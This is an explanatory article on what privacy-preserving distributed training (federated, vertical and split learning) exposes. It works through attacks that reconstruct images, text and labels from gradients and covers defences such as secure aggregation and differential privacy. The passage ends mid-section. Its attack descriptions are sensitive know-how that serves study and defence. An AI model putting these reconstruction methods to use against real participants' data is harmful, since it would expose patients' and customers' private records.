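# What must be protected in privacy-preserving distributed training: inputs, labels, model architecture and contributor identity

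## Who trains together, what they exchange, and the four things they may want to hide

Privacy-preserving distributed training methods let several parties train one machine-learning model without putting their data in one place. Hospitals are the usual example. Few have enough cases of their own to train a good diagnostic model, and cost, privacy and regulation often stop them from pooling records (Boutros, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). Banks have the same problem when training models to detect fraud. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions working systems for both hospitals and banks, as well as Google's own, which trains on what people type on their phones.

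Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, and a software company want to train a neural network that takes a chest scan and outputs a diagnosis. The hospitals have the scans and the diagnoses. The company has computing power, and perhaps a network design that it hopes to sell.

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a computer runs a record (the input) forward through the layers and compares the output with the right answer (the label), using a loss function that measures the error. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Finally, it adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Distributed methods differ in where they interrupt this loop to send information to another party.

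### One round of federated learning

Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016. It fits the case where each hospital has different patients but the same kind of data. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps, which in the example run as follows:

1. The company chooses the hospitals for this round. With only three, it takes them all.
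2. It sends each hospital the current weights and a training program.
3. Each hospital runs the program on its own scans and diagnoses and ends up with slightly different weights.
4. Each hospital sends the difference, called an update, to the company, which averages the three.
5. The company applies the average to the shared model, and the next round begins.

In Federated Averaging, the best-known version, hospitals with more records count for more:

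$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_A}{n}\,w_A + \frac{n_B}{n}\,w_B + \frac{n_C}{n}\,w_C$$

Here $w_A$ is the set of weights hospital A arrived at, $n_A$ is the number of its records and $n$ is the total number of records. If A has 6,000 scans, B 3,000 and C 1,000, their weights are multiplied by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

No scan or diagnosis leaves a hospital. The company sees three separate updates, knows which hospital sent each, and needs the record counts to average them. This is a privacy risk because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training records from an update. The hospitals see the complete model at the start of every round. They do not receive each other's updates, but with so few participants they can come close to working them out. Hospital C knows its own contribution and the weighting, so it can subtract that contribution from the new model to get the combined contribution of A and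 B.

On phones, the same subtraction reveals much less because a typical round includes 50 to 5,000 devices. Kairouz and colleagues call this setting "cross-device" and the hospital one "cross-silo". Cross-silo training usually has 2 to 100 clients, which the server can address by name, whereas cross-device training doesn't use client identifiers.

### One round of vertical federated learning

Now suppose that the same patients have visited all three hospitals. A has their scans, B has their blood tests, and C has their diagnoses and general records. This is the vertical case, in which the parties hold different features of the same people. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) calls the party with the labels the active party and the others passive parties. The active party, here C, coordinates the training. The software company isn't needed, though it could manage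 the encryption keys in some designs that use a third party for this.

Before training, the hospitals have to match their patients. They typically use private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the patient IDs they have in common but hides the rest of each list. If C is a cancer clinic, A therefore learns which of its patients have been there.

A round then goes like this:

1. C picks a small batch of patients and sends their IDs to A and B.
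2. A runs each patient's scan through its own network and sends the output, $H_A$, to C. B does the same with its blood tests and sends $H_B$.
3. C combines these with the output of its own network, feeds them into a top network that only C holds, and compares the predictions with the diagnoses to get the loss $\ell$.
4. C updates its networks. It sends A the gradient $\partial \ell/\partial H_A$ and B the gradient $\partial \ell/\partial H_B$, which show how a change in each patient's numbers would have changed the loss.
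5. A and B turn these into gradients for their own weights and update them.

For the last step A uses the chain rule, summing over the patients $i$ in the batch, with $\theta_A$ for its own weights:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_A} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H_{i,A}}\,\frac{\partial H_{i,A}}{\partial \theta_A}$$

C receives a separate list of numbers for each patient from each partner, whereas a federated update combines many records. A and B never receive the diagnoses, but the gradient they receive for each patient depends on that patient's diagnosis.

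The exchange continues after training. No party holds the whole model, so C cannot diagnose a new patient alone. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes a procedure in which the active party, here C, broadcasts the patient's ID and asks the others for their outputs. A and B therefore learn which patient C is asking about each time.

### One round of split learning

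Split learning comes from Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*. They wanted data owners to borrow the power of one large computer without handing over raw data, and they wanted the computer's owner to keep control of the network's design. So they cut the network in two. In the example, where each hospital again has its own patients' scans and diagnoses, the company sends hospital A a description of the first few layers. A runs those and the company runs the rest:

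1. A runs a batch of scans through its layers as far as the last one it holds, the cut layer.
2. A sends the cut-layer outputs, often called smashed data, to the company together with the diagnoses.
3. The company runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and works backwards to the cut.
4. The company sends A the gradient at the cut layer. A finishes the backward pass and updates its own layers.

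When B's turn comes, it must first load A's current weights. It can download an encrypted copy from a server, or get A's network address from the company and fetch the weights directly. Gupta and Raskar show that this gives the same result as training on one machine, given the same starting weights and the same order of data.

The company sees the labels and one set of smashed data for every scan, but not the weights of the hospitals' layers. Hospitals inherit those layers from one another and never see the company's layers.

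In the U-shaped variant, the hospital keeps its labels. The company sends the output of its last layer back to the hospital, which runs the final layers, computes the loss and returns a gradient. This takes four messages per batch instead of two. *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (2019) illustrates this setup with three hospitals much like these. In another variant, described in *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018), a radiology centre and a pathology lab each run their own first layers and send the outputs to a server that joins them. Liu and colleagues point out that, apart from the name, this is vertical federated learning with a trainable top network.

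### The four-part list of 2018

The same MIT group put the question of what all this should protect in a survey, *No Peek* (2018), by Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues. They listed four things:

- input features, such as the scans;
- output labels or responses, such as the diagnoses;
- model details, including the architecture (the layout of the layers), the parameters (chiefly the weights) and the loss function;
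- identifiable information, such as which party contributed a given record.

The survey then compares federated learning, split learning and large-batch synchronous training. The third is close to federated learning, except that each participant sends a gradient after every batch and the server averages whichever gradients arrive first. According to the survey, none of the three reveals raw data, but all three reveal intermediate representations, meaning the activations, gradients or updates computed along the way. They differ in whether they reveal what the survey calls "hyperparameters", meaning the architecture and the learnt weights. Split learning comes out ahead because it does not reveal these, while the other two do.

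Split learning also required less computation from the hospitals. In one image-classification test with 100 clients, each client needed 0.15 teraflops under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning. Which method used less bandwidth depended on the number of clients. In a second test, federated learning needed 3 gigabytes per client and split learning needed 6 when there were 100 clients, but with 500 clients federated learning needed 2.4 and split learning 1.2.

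This judgement dates from 2018 and comes from the inventors of one of the three methods, and it needs some correction. The comparison has no column for labels, which basic split learning hands to the server, and none for contributor identity. The "no" under hyperparameters is also too generous. In Gupta and Raskar's protocol, the company specifies the hospitals' layers, so it knows their architecture and lacks only the weights, which the hospitals pass among themselves. The survey argued that smashed data are safe because they are hard to turn back into inputs without the weights. *LightSplit* (2026), a paper on defending split learning, describes an attack called UnSplit that attempts to recover the inputs knowing only the client's architecture.

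Later papers offer different lists. For example, *SoK: Private Knowledge Sharing in Distributed Learning* (Supeksala, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2025) identifies more than twenty "knowledge components" and groups them into update information, output information, parameter information and information specific to reinforcement learning. The 2018 list is a better starting point for deciding what to protect because it covers what parties may want to keep private, while the 2025 list covers what they send.

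### Hidden from whom, and when

What needs hiding also depends on who might see it. A hospital may be content for the company to know its diagnoses but object strongly to a rival hospital knowing them. Kairouz and colleagues distinguish four groups of observers: the clients, the server, the engineers who receive the trained models, and the rest of the world once a model is in use. The grid below instead merges everyone who can query the finished model into one column and adds the outsider, who has no part in training and no access to the model but may watch the network traffic. It assumes the basic form of each protocol, with encrypted connections and no other defence. "Indirectly" means that the observer gets something computed from the asset, which may or may not be enough to recover it.

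| Protocol and asset | Server | Other clients | User of the finished model | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated: inputs | Indirectly, from each update | Indirectly, from the averaged model | Indirectly, from the model | Nothing |
| Federated: labels | Indirectly, from each update | Indirectly, from the averaged model | Indirectly, from the model | Nothing |
| Federated: model details | Everything | Everything, every round | Everything if the weights are public, otherwise answers only | Nothing |
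| Federated: contributor identity | The sender of each update | Nothing direct | Possible traces in the model | Who connects to the server |
| Vertical: inputs | Indirectly, patient by patient | Indirectly, from gradients | Indirectly, from predictions | Nothing |
| Vertical: labels | Everything (the server owns them) | Indirectly, patient by patient | Indirectly, from predictions | Nothing |
| Vertical: model details | Its own networks | Their own networks | Answers only | Nothing |
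| Vertical: contributor identity | Which patients the parties share | Which patients the parties share | Possible traces in predictions | Who connects to the server |
| Split: inputs | Indirectly, scan by scan | Indirectly, from inherited layers | Indirectly, from predictions | Nothing |
| Split: labels | Everything (indirectly if U-shaped) | Indirectly, from inherited layers | Indirectly, from predictions | Nothing |
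| Split: model details | Its own layers, and the design of the clients' | The clients' layers | Answers only | Nothing |
| Split: contributor identity | The sender of each batch | The previous client's address, if they connect directly | Possible traces in predictions | Who connects to the server |

Federated learning does not hide the model from the participants, and no basic protocol hides from the server which hospital is training. In the rows for inputs and labels, nearly every cell outside the last column is marked "indirectly", and much of the dispute over those two assets is about how much exposure that word covers.

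An attacker's options also depend on when it sees the model. Someone who holds only the finished model can try membership inference, to learn whether a particular patient was in the training data, or model inversion, to infer that patient's sensitive attributes. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) reviews both, along with model stealing, in which an attacker recovers the weights by querying the model and studying its answers. A participant in federated learning has more information, because it sees the shared model change from round to round. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, treats these changes as a separate source of leakage that allows attacks beyond those on a single round.

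### Two kinds of adversary

Any claim that a protocol hides something also depends on an assumption about how the observer behaves. An honest-but-curious adversary follows the protocol but keeps and analyses everything it receives. A malicious adversary may depart from the protocol in any way. For example, an honest-but-curious company would store and study every update from hospital B, while a malicious one might also send B a model altered to make B's next update more revealing. *SoK: Verifiable Cross-Silo FL* (2024) adds an intermediate type, the forger, who may submit false data but otherwise follows the protocol.

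According to *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026), most work that combines cryptography with joint training makes the weaker assumption, that parties are honest-but-curious and do not collude, for efficiency. For split learning, LightSplit defends the honest-but-curious part by arguing that clients can detect the known active attacks, which leaves passive reconstruction as the main practical threat. The assumption that parties do not collude is harder to accept for a group of three. Suppose the company can see only the sum of the three updates. If A and B give it their updates, it can subtract them from the sum to get C's.

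### Tools for emptying the cells

Four technologies limit what the parties see while they compute:

- Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no single update.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a party do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.
- Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed result.
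- A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that hides its memory from the machine's operator and can prove which code it runs; in Google's current system, phones upload their encrypted training data to such hardware.

Liu and colleagues rank vertical protocols by how much they hide. At level P-0, the other parties can see the labels or the model. At P-1, each party keeps its records and model to itself, but the per-patient outputs and gradients travel unencrypted, as in the round above. P-2 encrypts those messages, and P-3 reveals nothing except each party's trained model. P-4 reveals only the final predictions, but the computation it requires limits its use on large problems.

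None of this limits what the result itself gives away. A perfectly encrypted training run can still produce a model that has memorised a patient. Differential privacy addresses that problem by adding random noise, and it comes with a definition. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one contribution. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

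$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

This means that any result of training would have been almost as likely without that contribution. $\varepsilon$ limits how much the two likelihoods can differ, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 1, an attacker who starts at even odds on whether a patient's record was used can reach at most 73% confidence. If $\varepsilon$ is 10 instead, the limit is above 99.99%, so the guarantee rules out very little, although real attacks may fall well short of that limit.

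In 2018, *No Peek* stated that federated learning had no theoretical privacy guarantee. Some federated models now have one. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports more than thirty Google keyboard models trained with differential privacy, with $\varepsilon$ from 0.994 to 13.69. These guarantees assume that the server adds the noise honestly. They limit what a user of the finished model can learn about the training data, but do not change the server's column of the grid.

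The definition also depends on what counts as one contribution. The guarantee covers a single patient's scan if $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, and a whole client if they differ in everything that client supplied. The keyboard case needs client-level privacy because one person types many sentences. For the three hospitals, client-level privacy would hide whether hospital B took part, but the noise would have to mask the removal of 3,000 scans out of 10,000, and a model trained under that much noise may not be useful.

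## The view that inputs come first: keep records at home and hide the updates

Many researchers take privacy in joint training to mean that nobody outside a hospital sees its scans. They are happy for every participant to have the model, since the hospitals joined to get a better one.

In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015), Shokri and Shmatikov argued for keeping records at home because of what happens once a company collects them. The company keeps them indefinitely, and the people they describe can't delete them or decide what anyone learns from them. Photos and recordings also capture things nobody meant to share, such as licence plates and other people's voices. Courts can subpoena the collection, and intelligence agencies can spy on it. But a clinic that can't pool its records with others can train only on its own patients, who may be too alike for the model to work well elsewhere.

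Shokri and Shmatikov proposed leaving the records where they are and sharing as little as possible of what training produces. Each participant trains on its own data and uploads only some of the resulting weight changes, usually the largest, and a server adds these to a shared copy of the model. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they report 99.14% accuracy when participants share 10% of the changes and 98.71% when they share 1%. Pooling all the data gave 99.17%, and a participant working alone reached 93.16%. On a harder set of photographed house numbers, sharing 1% gave 89.86%, against 92.99% for pooling and 81.82% for working alone. Participants therefore got most of the benefit of pooling while appearing to reveal very little. Shokri and Shmatikov described the remaining leakage as "indirect" and suggested adding noise to reduce it.

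### Google's four principles

Google's federated learning researchers started from the same idea. In 2021 they published four privacy principles, which Daly and colleagues restate in *Federated Learning in Practice*:

- Data minimisation: everyone involved sees as little as possible at every stage. The phone sends a narrow update instead of the text, the server adds up the updates in memory, and the engineers see only the total.
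- Anonymisation: whatever leaves the system, including the trained model, should hardly depend on whether any one person took part. Differential privacy is the formal version of this.
- Transparency and control: users can find out which data a computation uses and for what purpose, and have a say in it.
- Verifiability: users, or outside auditors, can check all these claims.

Daly and colleagues acknowledge that Google's early systems fell well short of this list. From 2017 to 2020 they offered minimisation but no formal anonymisation, and a dishonest server could have studied individual updates. Later systems added secure aggregation and differential privacy, but users still could not check what the server did.

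The same paper changes the definition of federated learning. The 2019 definition required each client's raw data to stay where it was. The 2024 definition requires clients to keep full control over their data, over which computations may use it and over how anonymous the results must be. Keeping records at home is now only one way to give clients that control. Daly and colleagues could therefore still call Google's new system federated learning in 2026, even though phones upload their encrypted records to trusted hardware.

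Hospitals that run the basic protocol still rely on the older idea of keeping records on site, so their patients' privacy depends heavily on what an update reveals.

### Why an update contains its inputs

Take the simplest part of a network, a linear layer. It multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a list of numbers $b$, called the bias, so that $y = Wx + b$. By the chain rule, the gradients for row $i$ of the weights and for the matching bias are

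$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y_i}\,x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y_i}$$

The weight gradient is the bias gradient times the input $x$. The update contains both gradients, so anyone who sees it can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get $x$, unless the bias gradient is zero.

Suppose hospital B trains a layer with a single output on one patient, whose two measurements are $x = (2, 5)$. The weights are $(0.5, 0.2)$ and the bias is $0.1$, so the output is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.1 = 2.1$. The correct output is 3. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient at the output is $2.1 - 3 = -0.9$. The hospital sends a weight gradient of $-0.9 \times (2, 5) = (-1.8, -4.5)$ and a bias gradient of $-0.9$. The company divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets $(2,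 5)$, the patient's exact measurements.

This trick fails when a batch contains more than one patient. If a second patient has measurements $(4, 1)$ and a correct answer of 2, the output is 2.3 and the error is 0.3, which gives a weight gradient of $(1.2, 0.3)$ and a bias gradient of $0.3$. The gradients for the two patients add up to $(-0.6, -4.2)$ and $-0.6$. Division now gives $(1, 7)$, which matches neither patient's measurements. The total contains both sets of measurements mixed together, and most later work on these attacks is about separating them.

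*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that an attacker can recover a single input to a fully connected layer (the kind just described) wherever that layer sits in the network. If the network has only such layers, this yields the original record. Image networks usually start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and have a fully connected layer only at the end. In these networks, the division gives the features that the earlier layers computed, and the attacker has to search for the picture itself.

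### Searching for the image

The attacker looks for an image that would have produced the update it observed. It starts from random noise, computes the gradient that this noise would produce, measures the distance to the observed gradient $g$ and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. Then it repeats the process many times. Written as an optimisation problem, this is

$$\min_{x}\; \big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x, y) - g \big\rVert^2$$

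where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In training, the data stay fixed and the weights change; here it is the other way round. The attacker can usually work out the label $y$ beforehand from the last layer's gradient.

Zhu, Liu and Han used this method in 2019 to recover images from a four-layer network, in batches of up to eight. Geiping and colleagues considered this attack and similar ones contrived because they relied on small, smooth networks, often with random weights. When Geiping's group tried the same approach on a trained ResNet, a standard deep image network, it failed completely.

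Their own version compares only the directions of the two gradients. They argue that a gradient's length mainly reflects how well the model already handles the example, whereas its direction depends much more on the content. They also added a penalty, $\mathrm{TV}(x)$, for images in which neighbouring pixels differ a lot:

$$\min_{x}\; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x,y),\, g\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x,y)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

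This attack recovered recognisable photographs from a trained network with 152 layers, so depth offered little protection. The results varied a lot between pictures. A photo of two fish came out clearly, while the reconstruction of a black swan revealed almost nothing. From a batch of 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a handful could be recognised. A hospital therefore can't tell a patient in advance whether their image would be recognisable.

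### Secure aggregation: hiding each update in a sum

In all these attacks, the server analyzes one client's update. But it needs only the sum of all clients' updates, and secure aggregation lets it see only that sum. In the standard design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose each hospital's update is a single number, 4 for A, 7 for B and 1 for C. A and B agree on the mask 20, A and C on 35, and B and C on 11. The arithmetic wraps round at 100, so −2 becomes 98.

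| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20, +35 | 59 |
| B | 7 | −20, +11 | −2, sent as 98 |
| C | 1 | −35, −11 | −45, sent as 55 |

The server adds 59, 98 and 55 to get 212, which wraps round to 12. This is the true total, $4 + 7 + 1$, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing about A's update from the 59 alone, because the masks are random and every number from 0 to 99 was equally likely whatever the update was. If the hospitals want a weighted average, each multiplies its model weights by its record count before masking.

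In practice, a mask has to be as long as the model, which may mean millions of numbers. Instead of exchanging them all, two clients agree on a short secret and each expands it into the same random sequence. Dropouts are harder to handle, because if a phone loses its connection halfway through, its partners' masks stay in the total with nothing to cancel them. In the protocol that Google's researchers published in 2017, each client splits its secrets into shares and distributes them to the others, so that enough of the remaining clients together can reconstruct the missing secrets.

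Daly and colleagues report that Google has used an efficient version with models of millions of parameters and thousands of clients per round. The guarantee holds against an honest-but-curious server. Of the four principles, it provides minimisation but not anonymisation, because the total still depends on everything that went into it.

### Recovering text from a sum

An attacker trying to recover text can test every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in a language model's limited vocabulary. Text at first looked safer than images because an attacker can't adjust a token slightly, as it can a pixel, and because a nearly correct reconstruction is less useful when the error is in a name or a dose.

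DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, does this. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, explain how it works. The model represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers, its embedding, and $d$ is called the hidden dimension. Suppose a batch contains $T$ tokens, and stack their representations as the rows of a matrix $Z$. An early step in the model multiplies $Z$ by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to give $Q = ZW_Q$, and the gradient for that matrix is

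$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q}$$

This is the linear-layer formula applied to many inputs at once. Every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the batch's token vectors, so the rank of the gradient (the number of independent directions in it) can't exceed $T$.

With a hidden dimension of three and two tokens in the batch, the columns all lie in one plane. The attacker checks which tokens in the vocabulary also lie in that plane. The two that the client used will, and almost no others. A similar test at the next layer recovers their order, because a token's representation there depends on the tokens before it.

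If the batch has three tokens, the plane usually becomes the whole three-dimensional space, so every token in the vocabulary passes. DAGER therefore stops working once the number of tokens reaches the hidden dimension, which is 768 in the small model Pythia-160M and 4,096 in the larger GPT-J-6B. A handful of clients with a few dozen sentences each will easily exceed 768 tokens.

In *SOMP* (Li and Li, March 2026), the attacker builds whole candidate sentences from plausible tokens and computes the gradient each would have produced. The attacker then searches for a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one, by taking the best match, subtracting that sentence's contribution and looking for the best match to the remainder. The paper measures success with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap between recovered and original words out of 100. For batches of eight film reviews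 on GPT-J, SOMP scored 88 and DAGER 69. SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

The attacker in that paper is the server. Later that year Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that another client can do it. The attacker begins with the subtraction that hospital C could make in the three-hospital example. If $\theta_t$ is the model before a round, $\theta_{t+1}$ the model after it and $\eta$ the server's step size, the plain average of the clients' gradients is

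$$G = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t+1}}{\eta}$$

With $c$ clients in the round, taking out the attacker's own gradient $G_{\text{own}}$ leaves the average of the others:

$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

From there the attack proceeds in a loop:

1. List the tokens the others used. In models with separate input and output embeddings, only tokens that occurred in the text have a non-zero gradient in the input table, so the attacker just reads them off.
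2. Build candidate sentences from these tokens, one token at a time, keeping those that fit the gradient at the output layer and read like fluent language.
3. Compute each candidate's own gradient and look for it in $R$. A sentence that was really in the data should appear there at the same strength for several of its tokens, including one near the end.
4. Subtract the confirmed sentences from $R$ and start again on what is left.

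The subtraction nearly doubled the number of sentences recovered in one test on Pythia-160M, where four other clients each had 32 short sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes added 49. All 100 were exact, even though the batch had 2,048 tokens and the model's hidden dimension is 768. On aggregates of up to four times the hidden dimension, the attack recovered at most 80.2% of the clients' sentences. It also extracted names and phone numbers exactly as written from a set of company emails.

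The earlier attacks recovered no complete sentences in these tests, but the comparison slightly understates DAGER's performance. DAGER can't recover the last token of a sentence, so exact scoring gives it no credit for a sentence that is otherwise complete.

The attack also requires the clients to fine-tune all of the weights (continue training a ready-made model) and the server to average their raw gradients. The attacker needs the weights, which basic federated learning gives to every participant. The full method also assumes an internal design called parallel-residual, which Pythia and GPT-J have but many models lack. On GPT-2, which lacks this design, Shrikanth and colleagues used a reduced version that accepted 57 sentences over all their tests, 38 of them correct. Long sentences also caused errors, and at 96 tokens a third of the accepted sentences were wrong. The attack recovered nothing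 when the server used FedAdam, an update rule that rescales the change to each weight, though Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attacker might be able to account for the rescaling.

Secure aggregation doesn't help against the attacking client. Shrikanth and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from how secure aggregation works. The masks cancel in the total, the server applies the total to the model, and every client receives the updated model, which is all the attacking client uses. An honest-but-curious server could try the same attack on the total it receives. In that case, the records are protected by the difficulty of unmixing the total, which depends on how much data is in it.

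### Are these attacks realistic?

Before 2020, it was fair to say that gradient inversion worked only under laboratory conditions, with tiny batches, one training step per round and no noise, and this is still a common objection.

The point about batches is now much weaker, though it still holds at large scale. When the total covered 512 sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered just over 40% of them, and recovery fell towards zero as they added more text. Their method would probably fail on a round with thousands of phones, but three hospitals fine-tuning a model on short clinical notes are much closer to the conditions in which it succeeds.

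Multiple local steps ought to make things harder for the attacker. If a client takes $K$ steps, its update is a sum of gradients, each computed at different weights:

$$w_0 - w_K = \eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla \ell(w_k)$$

The server knows the weights at the start and the end but not in between. Geiping and colleagues found that 100 steps did nothing to protect a single image, but they used a very small step size, so the weights probably didn't move far. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) tested the same method in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, and it did badly, with a typical pixel error of about 18% of the full brightness range after 100 steps and 24% after 250.

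Newer attacks estimate the path the weights took. One from 2023 assumes a straight line from start to end and matches the gradient at a single point on it, and a 2025 successor allows a curve. Ghosh and Bhattacharya also fit a curve, but they average the gradient over seven points along it, which is closer to what the client's sum contains. This reduced the typical error to about 5% after 100 steps and 7% after 250. The tests used small networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result may not hold for full-size chest scans. The attacker also needs to see one client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

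For text, extra local training steps seem to make little difference to how much an attacker can recover from an update. Li and Li's attack scored 99 on ROUGE-1 when a client had gone through its data twice and 96 when it had done so twenty times. Shrikanth and colleagues tried 20 combinations of step counts and learning rates and found no change in recovery.

Noise has a much larger effect. In the test where Shrikanth and colleagues had recovered 100 sentences, every level of noise they tried reduced that number to zero. Clipping the gradients, which limits their size, had no effect without noise. These results don't show that a little noise is enough, because both their attack and DAGER depend on near-exact checks, such as whether a token lies in the plane, and even tiny errors make those checks fail. TIGER, the attack by Kalikman and colleagues, instead adjusts the embeddings to bring them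 as close to the plane as possible. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for 16-token texts on Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each number in the gradient.

| Noise $\sigma$ | DAGER, one text | TIGER, one text | TIGER, eight texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

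When Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned the model with noisy gradients, its accuracy hardly fell until $\sigma$ passed 0.01. The noise levels in the table therefore have little effect on accuracy, but none of them hid a single short text. Storing the gradients at lower precision also reduced DAGER's score to zero, while TIGER lost only a few points. SOMP is less robust to noise than TIGER. In a small test on single texts by Li and Li, its score fell from 78 at the lowest noise level to below 10 at $\sigma = 0.0005$.

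It is hard to say from this how much noise would be enough, because $\sigma$ alone doesn't determine the privacy guarantee. Differentially private training first clips each client's update to a maximum length, then adds noise proportional to that maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1 and the noise on each number in the total has a standard deviation of 1. After averaging over 1,000 clients, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, as in the last row of the table. But this noise would be hiding one client's share of an average over 1,000, whereas TIGER's attacker had one client's whole, unclipped gradient. None of the three text papers gives an $\varepsilon$ for its noise, so we can't tell from them which formal guarantees would stop the attacks.

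It also matters who adds the noise. If the server adds it to the total before updating the model, the other clients see only a noisy result, but the server has already seen the clean total. If each client instead adds a little noise before masking its update, the server never sees a clean total either. Google did this for the models that help Android users select text. According to Daly and colleagues, the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, and the developers could only test whether the models had memorised planted phrases. The formal guarantees for Google's keyboard models used to depend on trusting the server to add the noise. Daly and colleagues reported in 2026 that Google now trains such models in trusted hardware and that outsiders can check how the training code provides the guarantee.

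## The view that labels are the more valuable secret

Researchers who study joint training for advertising and finance tend to worry more about labels than about inputs. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard case. An online platform shows adverts for a shop, and the two want to train a model that predicts which users will buy. The platform knows what each user watches, but only the shop knows who bought, because purchases happen on its own website. Both know whose records they are using, so the platform lacks only the label, which is whether each user bought. The same is true in lending when several companies know the same borrower but only the lender knows who defaulted.

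Both are cases of vertical federated learning, with the shop or the lender as the active party. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, give several reasons for treating labels separately. The label may be the only sensitive part of a record. Models also memorise labels more easily than other attributes, because labels affect the loss most directly. A developer can leave out a sensitive feature and accept a slightly worse model, but can't train a classifier without labels. Labels are easier to protect in one respect, because their owner can delete them after training, whereas the model needs features for every new prediction.

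### How a gradient gives the label away

A classifier with $K$ classes ends with $K$ scores, $z_1$ to $z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class $c$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

To get the gradient, differentiate the loss with respect to each score. The first term gives $-1$ for the true class and 0 for the others, and the second gives $p_i$. So

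$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so the entry for the true class is always negative and all the others are positive.

A lender's model might sort borrowers into three classes: paid on time, paid late and defaulted. For one borrower the scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the borrower defaulted, the gradient is $(0.67, 0.24, -0.91)$. If the borrower paid late, it is $(0.67, -0.76, 0.09)$. Anyone who sees the gradient can identify the true class from the negative entry, even if the model gave that class a low probability.

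In some vertical systems, the active party adds up the parties' scores and applies softmax. Each party then receives this gradient, $p - y$, for every customer. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of up to 100% for inferring labels from its sign. Ordinary federated learning has the same weakness because the last layer usually has one bias per class, and the gradient for those biases is also $p - y$. An update computed from a single record therefore reveals its label, which is why attackers who reconstruct images can usually work out the label first.

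The gradients of the records in a batch add up, and the server can use the total to work out roughly how many records belong to each class. For example, an untrained three-class model gives every class a probability of about a third. If a batch has six, three and one records in the three classes, the summed gradient is about $(3.3 - 6,\ 3.3 - 3,\ 3.3 - 1)$, and the server can solve for the counts.

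### Size and direction at the cut layer

The shop can avoid sending $p - y$ by putting a trainable top network between the platform's output and the final score. With two classes there is one score, $z$, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a purchase. If $H$ is the platform's output for a user, the platform receives

$$g = (p - y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial H}$$

The platform does not know the top network's contribution, $\partial z/\partial H$, but Li and colleagues showed that the label still leaks in two ways.

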